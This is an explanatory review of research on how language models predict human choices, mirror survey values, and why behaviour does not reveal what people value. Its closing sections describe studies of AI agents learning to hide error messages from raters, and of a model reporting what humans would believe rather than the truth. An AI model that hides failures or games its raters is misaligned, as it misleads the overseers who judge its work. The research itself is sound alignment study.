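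*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well five models predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems, each of which at least 15 people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at .94 with the choices of an expected-value maximiser, but at only about .61 with people's actual choices. People's choices correlated with the maximiser's at only .48. In the Llama 3 family, the larger model predicted more rational choices than the smaller one (.80 against .57). GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were less rational than its predictions for people, and matched people's actual choices more closely.

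Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only .28 with the expected-value rule and .48 with people's choices. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to treat people as rational in some problems and ignore the probabilities altogether in others. A model that reasons step by step may therefore work out the best choice and then predict that the person will make it. Further training on records of people's choices can reduce this error.

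### Interpreting other people's choices

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, working out what someone likes from what they choose. They borrowed an experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X.

The standard account of how people do this assumes that the chooser is roughly rational. Let u be how much the chooser likes a sweet. The probability of taking X alone rather than a bag containing A and B is then

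P = exp(u_X) / (exp(u_X) + exp(u_A + u_B)).

If all three sweets are worth 1, the probability P of taking X is about 0.27. If X is worth 3 and the others are still worth 1, P is about 0.73. Taking X is therefore 2.7 times as likely under the second assumption, so an observer who sees someone take X and applies Bayes' rule will multiply the odds of the second assumption over the first by 2.7.

People's rankings fitted this account with a correlation of .98. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated with people's at .97. The correlation was .87 when the items were electric shocks instead of sweets. So when people interpret someone else's choices, they assume the rational rule, even though they depart from it in their own, and the models' rankings reflect the same assumption.

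Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. One is that editors remove mistakes and fallacies from much of the text that models learn from, which makes the writers look more rational than they are. The other is that raters who compare a model's answers during post-training may reward what they expect people to do. A third possibility is that in much writing about behaviour, one person explains what another did, so a model would learn the explanations along with the behaviour.

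The error is hard to notice because human reviewers share the assumption behind it. If a model predicts that a widow will compare funeral plans by their expected cost, a reviewer will probably find that believable, because the reviewer would have explained her decision the same way. Catching the mistake requires data on what widows actually buy.

### Newer models and games

The gamble study used models from 2024, and most later research has been on a different question. The closest to a repeat is *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), in which GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted real participants' choices between lotteries using the participants' age, gender, education and income. Both models were less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

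In other experiments, models made the choices themselves. Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as the pair from Kahneman and Tversky, but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that two models almost always chose the option with the highest expected value in a gambling task, while people's choices varied more. However, *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites evidence that models, like people, give too much weight to small probabilities when they read a description of a gamble.

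These results concern the models' own decisions, so they can't settle whether current models still overestimate people's rationality. A model could choose rationally while correctly predicting that people won't. In the gamble study, however, GPT-4o's own choices resembled its predictions of people's choices, and correlated at .90 with the expected-value rule.

Number-guessing games would be a good test of how well language models predict people's choices. In a "beauty contest" game, each player picks a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, for example two thirds. If you expect an average of 50 you should pick 33, but if everyone reasons like that you should pick 22, and repeating the argument leads to 0. A model that predicted ordinary players would follow the argument all the way would pick 0 and usually lose. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans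 expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, ran such a contest with real money, but they studied the human players' expectations rather than the models' predictions. People picked lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them picked 0. Those who picked 0 against models cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, a tendency to cooperate.

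### From realistic answers to correct effects

Suppose a funeral director wants to know whether putting a price list on the table would lead more clients to choose a plain coffin. Suppose also that 60 per cent choose one without the list and 62 per cent with it, so the effect is 2 points. One simulation predicts 55 per cent without the list and 65 per cent with it. Those predictions are off by only 5 and 3 points, but they imply an effect of 10 points. Another simulation predicts 45 and 47 per cent. Both predictions are 15 points too low, but the predicted effect is correct.

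If e₀ is the error in the model's predicted answer without the change and e₁ is the error with it, the error in the predicted effect of the change is e₁ − e₀. Errors common to both conditions cancel out. A close match to people's answers without the change shows that e₀ is small, but not whether e₁ is.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared how well language models predict people's answers with how well they predict treatment effects, meaning how much an intervention changes those answers. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and action on a practical task. Li and Ji also fitted two ordinary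 regression models to the participants' real answers. On average, the language models' errors were 1.07 times as large as the regressions' for individual answers, but 2.10 times as large for treatment effects. The regressions had the advantage of learning from the experiment itself, but someone who checked only the individual answers would still have thought the two methods nearly equivalent.

A realistic country was not a reliable one either. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was just .10.

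Li and Ji tried two ways of improving on a basic prompt, testing them first on participants who had seen no message, as a researcher would have to do before running a real experiment. One prompt showed the model answers from similar respondents. It gave the most accurate individual answers in all three models, so a careful researcher would have picked it. Worryingly, it made estimates of a message's effect worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's average error for the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. The other prompt followed a theory from psychology and had the model reason from values to beliefs to norms of behaviour. It improved eight of the nine effect estimates, although its individual answers were not consistently better.

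The models err partly because they tie actions too closely to attitudes. Belief in climate change and action on the task correlated at only .11 among real participants, compared with .39 among the participants GPT-4o-mini simulated with the basic prompt. When the researchers rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action moved in no consistent direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that gave the best effect estimates raised the correlation between belief and action to .75, even further from the human figure.

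*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* describes a related error. Models estimated how much people in 125 countries think others support climate action. GPT and Gemini became less accurate when the researchers told them how willing people really were to contribute, because they gave that information too much weight and didn't allow enough for how often people misjudge others. Claude and Llama became more accurate with the same information.

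Li and Ji tested small, cheap models, so the size of the errors may not carry over to the best current ones. But for any model, predicting people's answers accurately does not logically guarantee predicting effects accurately, and Hullman and colleagues build a general argument on this gap. Many researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it without human participants in a related one. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploratory work, such as deciding which of 20 leaflets to test on real people. They reject it as evidence for a causal claim, because no amount of agreement in the first setting rules out a systematic error in the second.

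For such claims they recommend statistical calibration, which combines many simulated results with a smaller number of real ones. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = model's estimate for the large sample + (people's result − model's estimate) for the small sample.

Suppose a model predicts that the price list will raise plain-coffin sales by 10 points across a large simulated clientele. Among the clients who take part in a real trial, it predicts 9 points, but the real effect is 3. The director therefore subtracts 6 points from the original prediction, which gives a final estimate of 4. This correction removes the model's bias on average if the people in the trial are a random sample of those the director cares about. The method still needs real participants. The simulated clients make the estimate more precise at little cost when the model predicts people's behaviour well, but if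 its predictions are poor, the director learns hardly more than he would from the trial alone.

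## Whose values language models express when given surveys

Researchers also give language models survey questions without asking them to predict anyone's answer, then check whose answers the models' answers resemble. A model that correctly predicts how Bulgarians answer a question about trust could still give a typical Swede's answer when the prompt doesn't mention Bulgaria. Such default answers matter most if they carry over into advice for users who say little about themselves.

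### Putting a questionnaire to a model

A typical prompt contains one survey question and its answer scale. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, took their questions from the European Social Survey, which is based on regular interviews across the continent. For the question of whether most people can be trusted, they asked each model for a whole number from 0 ("You can't be too careful") to 10. A model's answer to the same question often varies, so they asked each model 20 times and used its most frequent answer. Other researchers measure the probability that a model assigns to each option, or describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person would.

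Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for later work. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al.) compared models with demographic groups in the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al.) compared them with people in many countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Both used the probabilities models assigned to answers and compared whole distributions, according to a table of earlier work in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026). Santurkar's team found that two OpenAI models had generally liberal views but gave notably conservative answers about religion, according to *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

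### Three ways to miss a population

Suppose a survey asks how important a religious funeral is, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of 100 people in a town, 40 answer 1, 20 answer 3 and 40 answer 5. A model asked the same question 100 times gives 10 answers of 2, 80 of 3 and 10 of 4. Both averages are 3, so comparing averages shows a perfect match. But the variance is 3.2 for the town and 0.2 for the model, and the model never answers 1 or 5, the answers that 80 of the 100 people gave.

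This fault is too little spread. A model can also have a shifted average, for example if it usually answers 4 in a town that averages 3. One measure, the 2-Wasserstein distance, captures both faults. For a single question with roughly bell-shaped answers, its square is

W² = (μₘ − μₕ)² + (σₘ − σₕ)²,

where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and m and h stand for the model and the humans. If we apply the formula to the town, the shift contributes 0 and the difference in spread contributes (0.45 − 1.79)² = 1.8.

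Researchers can detect wrong links between answers only by looking at two or more questions together. Suppose 40 people in the town want a religious service and a burial, 40 want a secular service and a cremation, and the remaining 20 are split equally between the other two combinations. A model that gives each of the first two combinations half the time matches the town's average and spread exactly on each question. But the two answers correlate at 0.6 among the people and at 1 in the model, which never gives the combination of a religious service and a cremation that 10 people in the town want.

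### 106 models and the World Values Survey

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. The researchers gave 106 models 242 items from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people. Each item appeared with 625 backgrounds, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. The researchers converted both sets of answers into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values and measured the distances between them with a version of the formula above that covers all ten values at once.

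Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other (0.484). A shift in the average accounted for about 92 per cent of the squared distance. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than any national group.

Comparing models with countries is not enough to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models lie outside the range of human diversity, because national averages cancel out most of the differences between individuals and so lie close together. In the study, the average distance between people is 0.527, which is more than the greatest distance between countries. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.6 is only slightly unusual, at 0.608 from the global average, and the small model Hunyuan 7B is closer than most, at 0.410. GPT-5 (0.974) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.505) are much further out.

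It is also unclear which way the average has shifted. Most leading models resembled a type of respondent who makes up about a tenth of the human sample and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. However, Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek a 40-item questionnaire designed to measure Schwartz's values, and all three put a high priority on benevolence and universalism, which sit opposite power in Schwartz's circle.

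One possible reason for the disagreement is the way survey questions were matched to values. The World Values Survey was not built around Schwartz's theory, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models decide which values each question reflects. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, though benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to oneself, seems to fit better. The researchers treat unanimity as a sign of confidence, but language models often share errors, as they did when rating everyday norms. The same assignments applied to people and models, so mistakes in them could not create a gap where the answers were identical, but they could easily cause a real gap to be attributed to the wrong value.

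The finding about spread also needs qualifying, because a country's spread comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from differences between the 625 backgrounds. Each measurement of a model also averages the answers it might have given, weighted by their probability, which removes some variation before the spread is calculated. A model that gave the same sensible answer in every situation would have a very small spread, and a developer might be pleased with it. A small spread becomes a problem when someone uses the model to stand in for a population, or when millions of users with different values get the same advice.

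Other studies have found narrowing with different questions. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models substantially reduced the spread in well-being but largely preserved the differences between socioeconomic groups. Describing individual respondents to the model may not restore the missing variety. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tried this with two small models and 42 items from the European Social Survey. The models' answers reflected assumptions about each respondent's country more than the respondent's own attitudes.

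### Differences within Europe

A comparison with countries also hides the differences between people who live in the same one. Wightman and colleagues, who work at Ghent University, therefore compared ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with 50,116 individuals in 29 European countries and Israel. If a person's answer is aₚ, the model's is aₘ and the question has R options, their similarity on that question is

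A = 1 − |aₚ − aₘ| / R.

Averaging A over all the questions gives each person a score for each model.

The ten models' overall scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. The formula favours answers in the middle of the scale, so the scores don't reliably rank how well the models represent Europeans. If opinion is evenly spread over five options, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 and one that always answers 5 scores 0.60. That difference is about as large as the one between the highest and lowest scores in the study. Mistral Large, which had the second-highest score, tended to choose the midpoint.

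Comparing groups of people under the same models is more informative. Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.09, or a little under half a point on a five-point scale. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, and people who were most comfortable with their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who found it hardest to manage. People with more education and white-collar jobs also scored higher. The gap between women and men was only 0.01. Some groups choose extreme answers more often than others. The researchers tested whether this could explain the main findings by calculating scores for an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint, and found that it could not.

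These differences are modest, but nearly all the measures of social class show a difference in the same direction. Sweden is richer than Bulgaria, so the gap between the countries might simply reflect the gap between rich and poor individuals. To test this, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had about the same mix of 15 characteristics, including income, education, age and religion. The differences between countries barely shrank.

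A person's country explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, at least as much as all 15 characteristics together. Country and the characteristics combined explained at most 43 per cent. So even knowing a person's country, income, religion and job isn't enough to predict with much confidence how closely a model's answers will match that person's.

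The results also depend on which questions are used. Country explained much less for most of the models when only the survey's 21 abstract questions, which are based on Schwartz's theory, were counted. The full set adds practical and political topics such as climate change, gender equality and gay rights. On the last two, most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer, which may be why religious respondents scored lower. The main analysis also left out eight questions that at least one model refused to answer every time. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the study provides little evidence about some of the issues people disagree about most.

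### Possible causes of the skew

The most obvious candidate explanation is who writes online. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, report that English made up over 93 per cent of GPT-3's training data. Around 2020, internet access averaged 98 per cent in northern Europe and 29 per cent in Africa. In 2021 the researchers had an early version of GPT-3 summarise texts from several cultures. It recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations documents, whose wording many countries had negotiated, kept more of the original values. These are exploratory case studies of a model that no longer exists, but it had undergone very little post-training, so the distortions probably came from pretraining.

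The European data only partly support this explanation. People who spend the most time online had some of the highest similarity scores, as one would expect if they wrote more of the training text. But people who spend the least time online also had high scores, and Wightman and colleagues have no explanation for that.

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested one model in several languages. The model's moral judgments varied with the language, but this variation did not preserve the moral differences between countries. A developer therefore can't assume that a multilingual model learns the values of each language's speakers from text in that language, or that it will express Polish values when asked a question in Polish.

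A second possible source of the skew is the people who judge answers during post-training. Khan and colleagues point out that methods such as RLHF tend to optimise for annotators' approval. If the annotators are better educated than the public, the model's answers could drift towards the views of educated people. This is plausible, but none of these survey studies compared models trained on the judgments of different annotators, so they don't show how much of the skew it explains.

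Post-training could also narrow a model's answers even if the annotators were perfectly representative. Suppose 60 per cent of them prefer "yes" to some question and 40 per cent prefer "no". A model trained only to win approval does best by answering "yes" every time, which turns a 60–40 split into unanimity. (How reward models combine disagreeing judgments is a subject of its own.)

Zhang and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. In the three pairs they illustrate, post-training packed the answers more closely together. Its effect on the average was less consistent. On the study's two-dimensional map of values, post-training brought Qwen2.5-14B closer to the human centre, from 6.4 units away to 2.9, but took Llama 3.1-8B further from it, from 1.7 to 7.7. Squeezing ten dimensions into two distorts distances, so these figures are rough.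 Still, they give little support to the idea that post-training always makes models less like people. The details of the training seem to matter more. (The study also tested ways of steering models towards chosen values.)

### How much the answers depend on the questionnaire

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers are reasonably stable. Khan and colleagues tested this on five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes don't affect a question's meaning, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. Reversing the options could therefore change which country's answers a model's answers most resembled.

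The team found similar instability in a simulated hiring task, in which models chose between cover letters rewritten to express opposing cultural values. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters changed its preferences considerably, especially between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook.

They also re-examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed preferences when it had to choose between lives in 11 countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. The neutral answer may be no more revealing than the forced one, since the model could have learned in post-training to avoid such questions. But because the preferences disappeared when one option was added, they are poor evidence that the model has a fixed scale of values.

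Telling a model whose views to express didn't solve the problem. Khan and colleagues prompted the models to answer as people from particular countries and used software to optimise the prompts. The gap between the models' answers and people's answers was still almost twice the gap between the answers of people in different countries. On this measure, a researcher who wanted to know what Nigerians think would have done better to ask people from another country than a model imitating Nigerians.

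Small models can change their answers even when the question stays the same. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four models each question ten times. On a 40-item questionnaire with six options per question, GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item. Mistral-7B never did, but when the prompts were changed slightly, it kept its original answer only about a fifth of the time. GLM4-9B was perfectly consistent on a separate set of dilemmas with two options each, and Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options partly explains the difference.

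The way researchers collect a model's answers also matters. Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models either gave only a number or reasoned first, and he recorded either the most probable response or many responses drawn at random according to their probabilities. The table shows how far Mistral's answers were from the average American's, measured as the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

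| How the model answered | Most probable response | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | .094 | .041 |
| Reasoning, then number | .188 | .022 |

For comparison, the difference between the United States and the United Kingdom was .009, and between Germany and Iran .069. Depending on the method, the same model could seem about as close to Americans as people in another Western country are, or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians. Libovický recommends letting models reason before answering and drawing at least 100 samples, whereas most earlier studies drew between one and ten.

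This also affects the criticism by Khan and colleagues, because most of their experiments used settings that return the most probable answer. Suppose that reversing the options lowers the probability of "agree" from 51 to 49 per cent. The most probable answer changes from "agree" to "disagree", but the average of many samples barely changes. The models may therefore be less unstable than their results suggest, although sampling would not remove every effect they found.

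Sampling also fails to reproduce how people's answers relate to each other. People who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, but many hold one view without the other. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, both for human respondents and for repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. The distance between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance between models and people ranged from 1.1 to 2.1, whichever method he used. With the method that brought Mistral closest to the average American, the distance was 1.62, because its answers were too strongly correlated. One reason may be that each model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, where it could follow the pattern of its own earlier answers.

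### Which findings hold up

The absolute scores are the least reliable results. When Wightman and colleagues resampled both the respondents and the models' answers, each model's overall score was unstable, but the differences between groups of people were stable. This makes sense because an odd answer from a model affects its comparisons with both Swedes and Bulgarians. The researchers didn't vary the wording of their prompts, so they can't rule out an effect like that of reversing the options.

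The skew towards richer, better-educated and more Western people has the strongest support, since researchers have found versions of it with different surveys, models and scoring methods. For instance, Libovický cites a study by Qu and Wang in which ChatGPT simulated public opinion better for Western, English-speaking countries than for others. The size of the skew is much less certain than its direction.

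There is also good evidence that models reproduce too little of the variety in a population, though how much is missing depends on what researchers count as variety. The 92 per cent figure for the shifted average is less certain, because it depends on mostly English prompts and on language models' judgments about which questions measure which values. The evidence for wrong links held under every method Libovický tried, but it comes from only four small models, and nobody has shown whether the largest current models have the same fault.

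## Why observed behaviour does not settle what people value

A model could match a whole town's survey answers and predict every choice its people made without identifying what they value, because different values can produce the same behaviour. Most of the research on inferring values from behaviour is mathematical, and some of it is older than language models.

### Working back from choices to goals

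In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An engineer who only wants a robot to copy an expert driver can use any reward function that produces good driving, but someone who wants to know what the driver cares about needs the one that describes the driver's own goals.

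Every such method needs a choice rule, an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to actions. Ng and Russell assumed that the person always acts optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, is the rule behind the sweets experiment: people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. For someone choosing between cake and salad,

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_cake − u_salad))),

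where u is how much she values each option and β is how reliably she picks the better one. If she takes cake on 73 of 100 occasions and β is 1, then cake is worth about 1 more to her than salad. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns raters' comparisons into reward scores, is the same rule applied to pairs of answers.

Ng and Russell noted that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, if a reward function assigns zero to every option, whatever a person does is optimal. They suggested choosing the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, but this is a rule of thumb, and the true reward function may be different.

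The general issue is identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Some failures are harmless. For example, behaviour can't distinguish a person's rewards from the same rewards doubled, but her preferences are the same either way. Other failures disappear with more varied observations. A man who buys a cheap plain coffin may want to save money or may like plain wood, and offering him an expensive plain one would help show which.

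### Cake, salad and the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a problem that more observation cannot fix. They modelled a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and habits. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

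Take a woman who always chooses cake over salad. At least three pairs fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Value of cake | Value of salad | Her choice | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option worth most | 1 | 0 | Cake | Serving cake |
| Perverse: picks the option worth least | −1 | 0 | Cake | Keeping cake away from her |
| Habitual: picks cake whatever it is worth | 0 | 0 | Cake | Nothing, since she doesn't care |

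Watching her eat for another ten years would not help, because all three pairs predict that she will choose cake every time. Asking her might not help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that reverses her preferences when she chooses food could also reverse them when she answers.

Even a complete record of a person's behaviour is consistent with opposite goals. Suppose the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. A planner is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour, and one that maximises this reward reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. A planner that minimises reward produces the same behaviour when the rewards are negated. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem shows more generally that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A system that makes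 no assumptions about the planner therefore can't rule out any goal. Whatever course of action it adopts, there is a possible reward function on which that course falls short by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists face a version of this problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help here. They measured the complexity of an object by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument has two steps:

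1. Any pair that fits can generate the person's behaviour, since a program only has to apply the planner to the rewards. The behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
2. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three odd pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore also at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

If the simplest fitting pair took a million bits to describe and the conversions took 500, each odd pair would need at most 1,000,500 bits. A sensible account of the woman would probably need more, because it would have to specify her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if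 the sensible account were simple, the same account with both the rewards and the planner reversed would be about equally simple.

The claim that sensible accounts are complex is a conjecture, supported by reasoning but not proved. The rest of the argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since anyone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Neither qualification makes simplicity a workable method, because someone would already have to know the true pair to design a language that favours it.

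In practice, developers avoid the problem the theorem describes by fixing the planner in advance. When training reward models for RLHF, for instance, they usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry rule. This produces a definite answer, so the next question is how wrong that answer can be when the rule is not quite right.

### Small errors in the choice rule

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a reward function inferred from behaviour can be very wrong if the inference assumes the wrong rule for how people choose. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all courses of action identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They then asked which errors in the assumed choice rule still guarantee a small distance between the inferred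 reward function and the true one.

One harmless error is a wrong value for β. If the cake-eater's β is really 2, cake is worth only 0.5 more to her than salad, but she still prefers cake.

An error in the discount factor, which measures how much less a person values a benefit for each period of delay, is far worse. If the assumed factor differs at all from the true one, the standard choice rules can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. In a simplified case, a man with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 can give up something worth 95 now to gain something worth 100 next year. He is indifferent, since 0.95 × 100 = 95. He would be just as indifferent if the figures were 95,000 and 100,000, so an observer can't tell the size of the stakes from his choices. An observer who assumed a factor of 0.96 would make an error that grows with the stakes, valuing the small exchange at 1 and the large one at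 1,000, although both are worth nothing to the man.

Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for errors about what a person's actions lead to. They also proved that no continuous choice rule is robust to small changes in the observed behaviour. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person choosing between burial and cremation prefers the one they pick more often, so a change in the data from 50.1 per cent burial to 49.9 per cent reverses the inferred preference.

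These results describe the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. The burial example also suggests a reason not to overinterpret them. The distance measure ignores how strong preferences are overall, so it counts a reversed preference as a total failure even when the person hardly cares. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the measure is demanding and that weaker guarantees might be possible with another. But their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong choice rules caused large errors in the inferred rewards and more accurate rules reduced them. Language models tend to predict that people will choose more rationally than they do, which is a wrong choice rule of this kind, so the size of typical errors matters in practice.

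Watching for longer may not expose the mistake. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, while an AI system sees only the picks. Suppose the user is trying out two florists, who deliver good flowers 80 and 50 per cent of the time. The user recognises good flowers 90 per cent of the time, but also mistakes bad ones for good 30 per cent of the time. The florists then seem to succeed at rates of

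0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60.

An unbiased user whose florists really succeed 78 and 60 per cent of the time will make the same sequences of choices, with the same probabilities, as the biased user. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method based on choices alone can tell these two users apart better than chance. Knowing the florists' true success rates would distinguish them, but an assistant often lacks that information.

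Intervening can help a system detect confirmation bias. A user with this bias discounts bad results from an option they already favour, and can get stuck with a worse option forever. If the system makes the favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will keep choosing it. The proof that this works requires the user to already be confident in the option, and the same test can fail for the florist customer's bias, which doesn't depend on prior beliefs. An assistant would also need a very strong justification for arranging a run of bad deliveries to learn about a customer. Whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias is an open problem.

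### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

RLHF collects deliberate judgments, which under favourable assumptions are more informative than everyday behaviour. If raters follow the Boltzmann rule and see everything that happened, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every possible course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the case where raters see only part of what happened.

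In one example, an AI agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. When a program is missing from the log, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the person values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −7 and a skipped installation at 0. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the missing entry hides a failure, they will value it at 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4, which is better than the −5 for a visible error. Training on their feedback therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. If they think the chance is 80 per cent, the value falls to −5.6, and training no longer favours hiding errors.

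Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent gets higher ratings by making people overestimate its work. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices too much to stop people from underestimating its work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that when training for appearances leads to worse behaviour than the best available, that behaviour must show at least one of the two faults, provided that what the rater sees depends only on what happened and not on chance.

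A developer who knows what the rater believes can't always correct for those beliefs. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the developer can infer only their average value from the feedback. An average of 10 could mean that the rater values both cases at 10, or that they value the honest success at 0 and the one with hidden errors at 20. A system that settled on the second pair of values would learn to hide errors, even if it modelled the rater's beliefs perfectly.

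In other cases the ambiguity disappears. Small errors in the developer's account of the rater's beliefs then lead to only small errors in the inferred values, unlike in Skalse and Abate's results. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four toy problems with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous there too.

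### What people would say and what is true

Raters could ask an AI system for information that it has and they lack, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it is hard to train a system to answer truthfully. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan that they rate highly. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

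To predict that footage correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed adding a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases simple enough that they knew the answer, and hope its answers stayed truthful in harder ones.

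Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts what the system represents into human terms, so after the theft it answers no. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so it answers yes. If the people who label the training examples make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers on those examples and receive the same penalty, so training does not favour the honest translator. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 990.

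The same ambiguity affects a system trained on people's judgments of what is good. It may learn what they would approve of if they knew the facts, or what they approve of given what they can see. These differ only when people are wrong about what happened, which is also when their labels are least useful.

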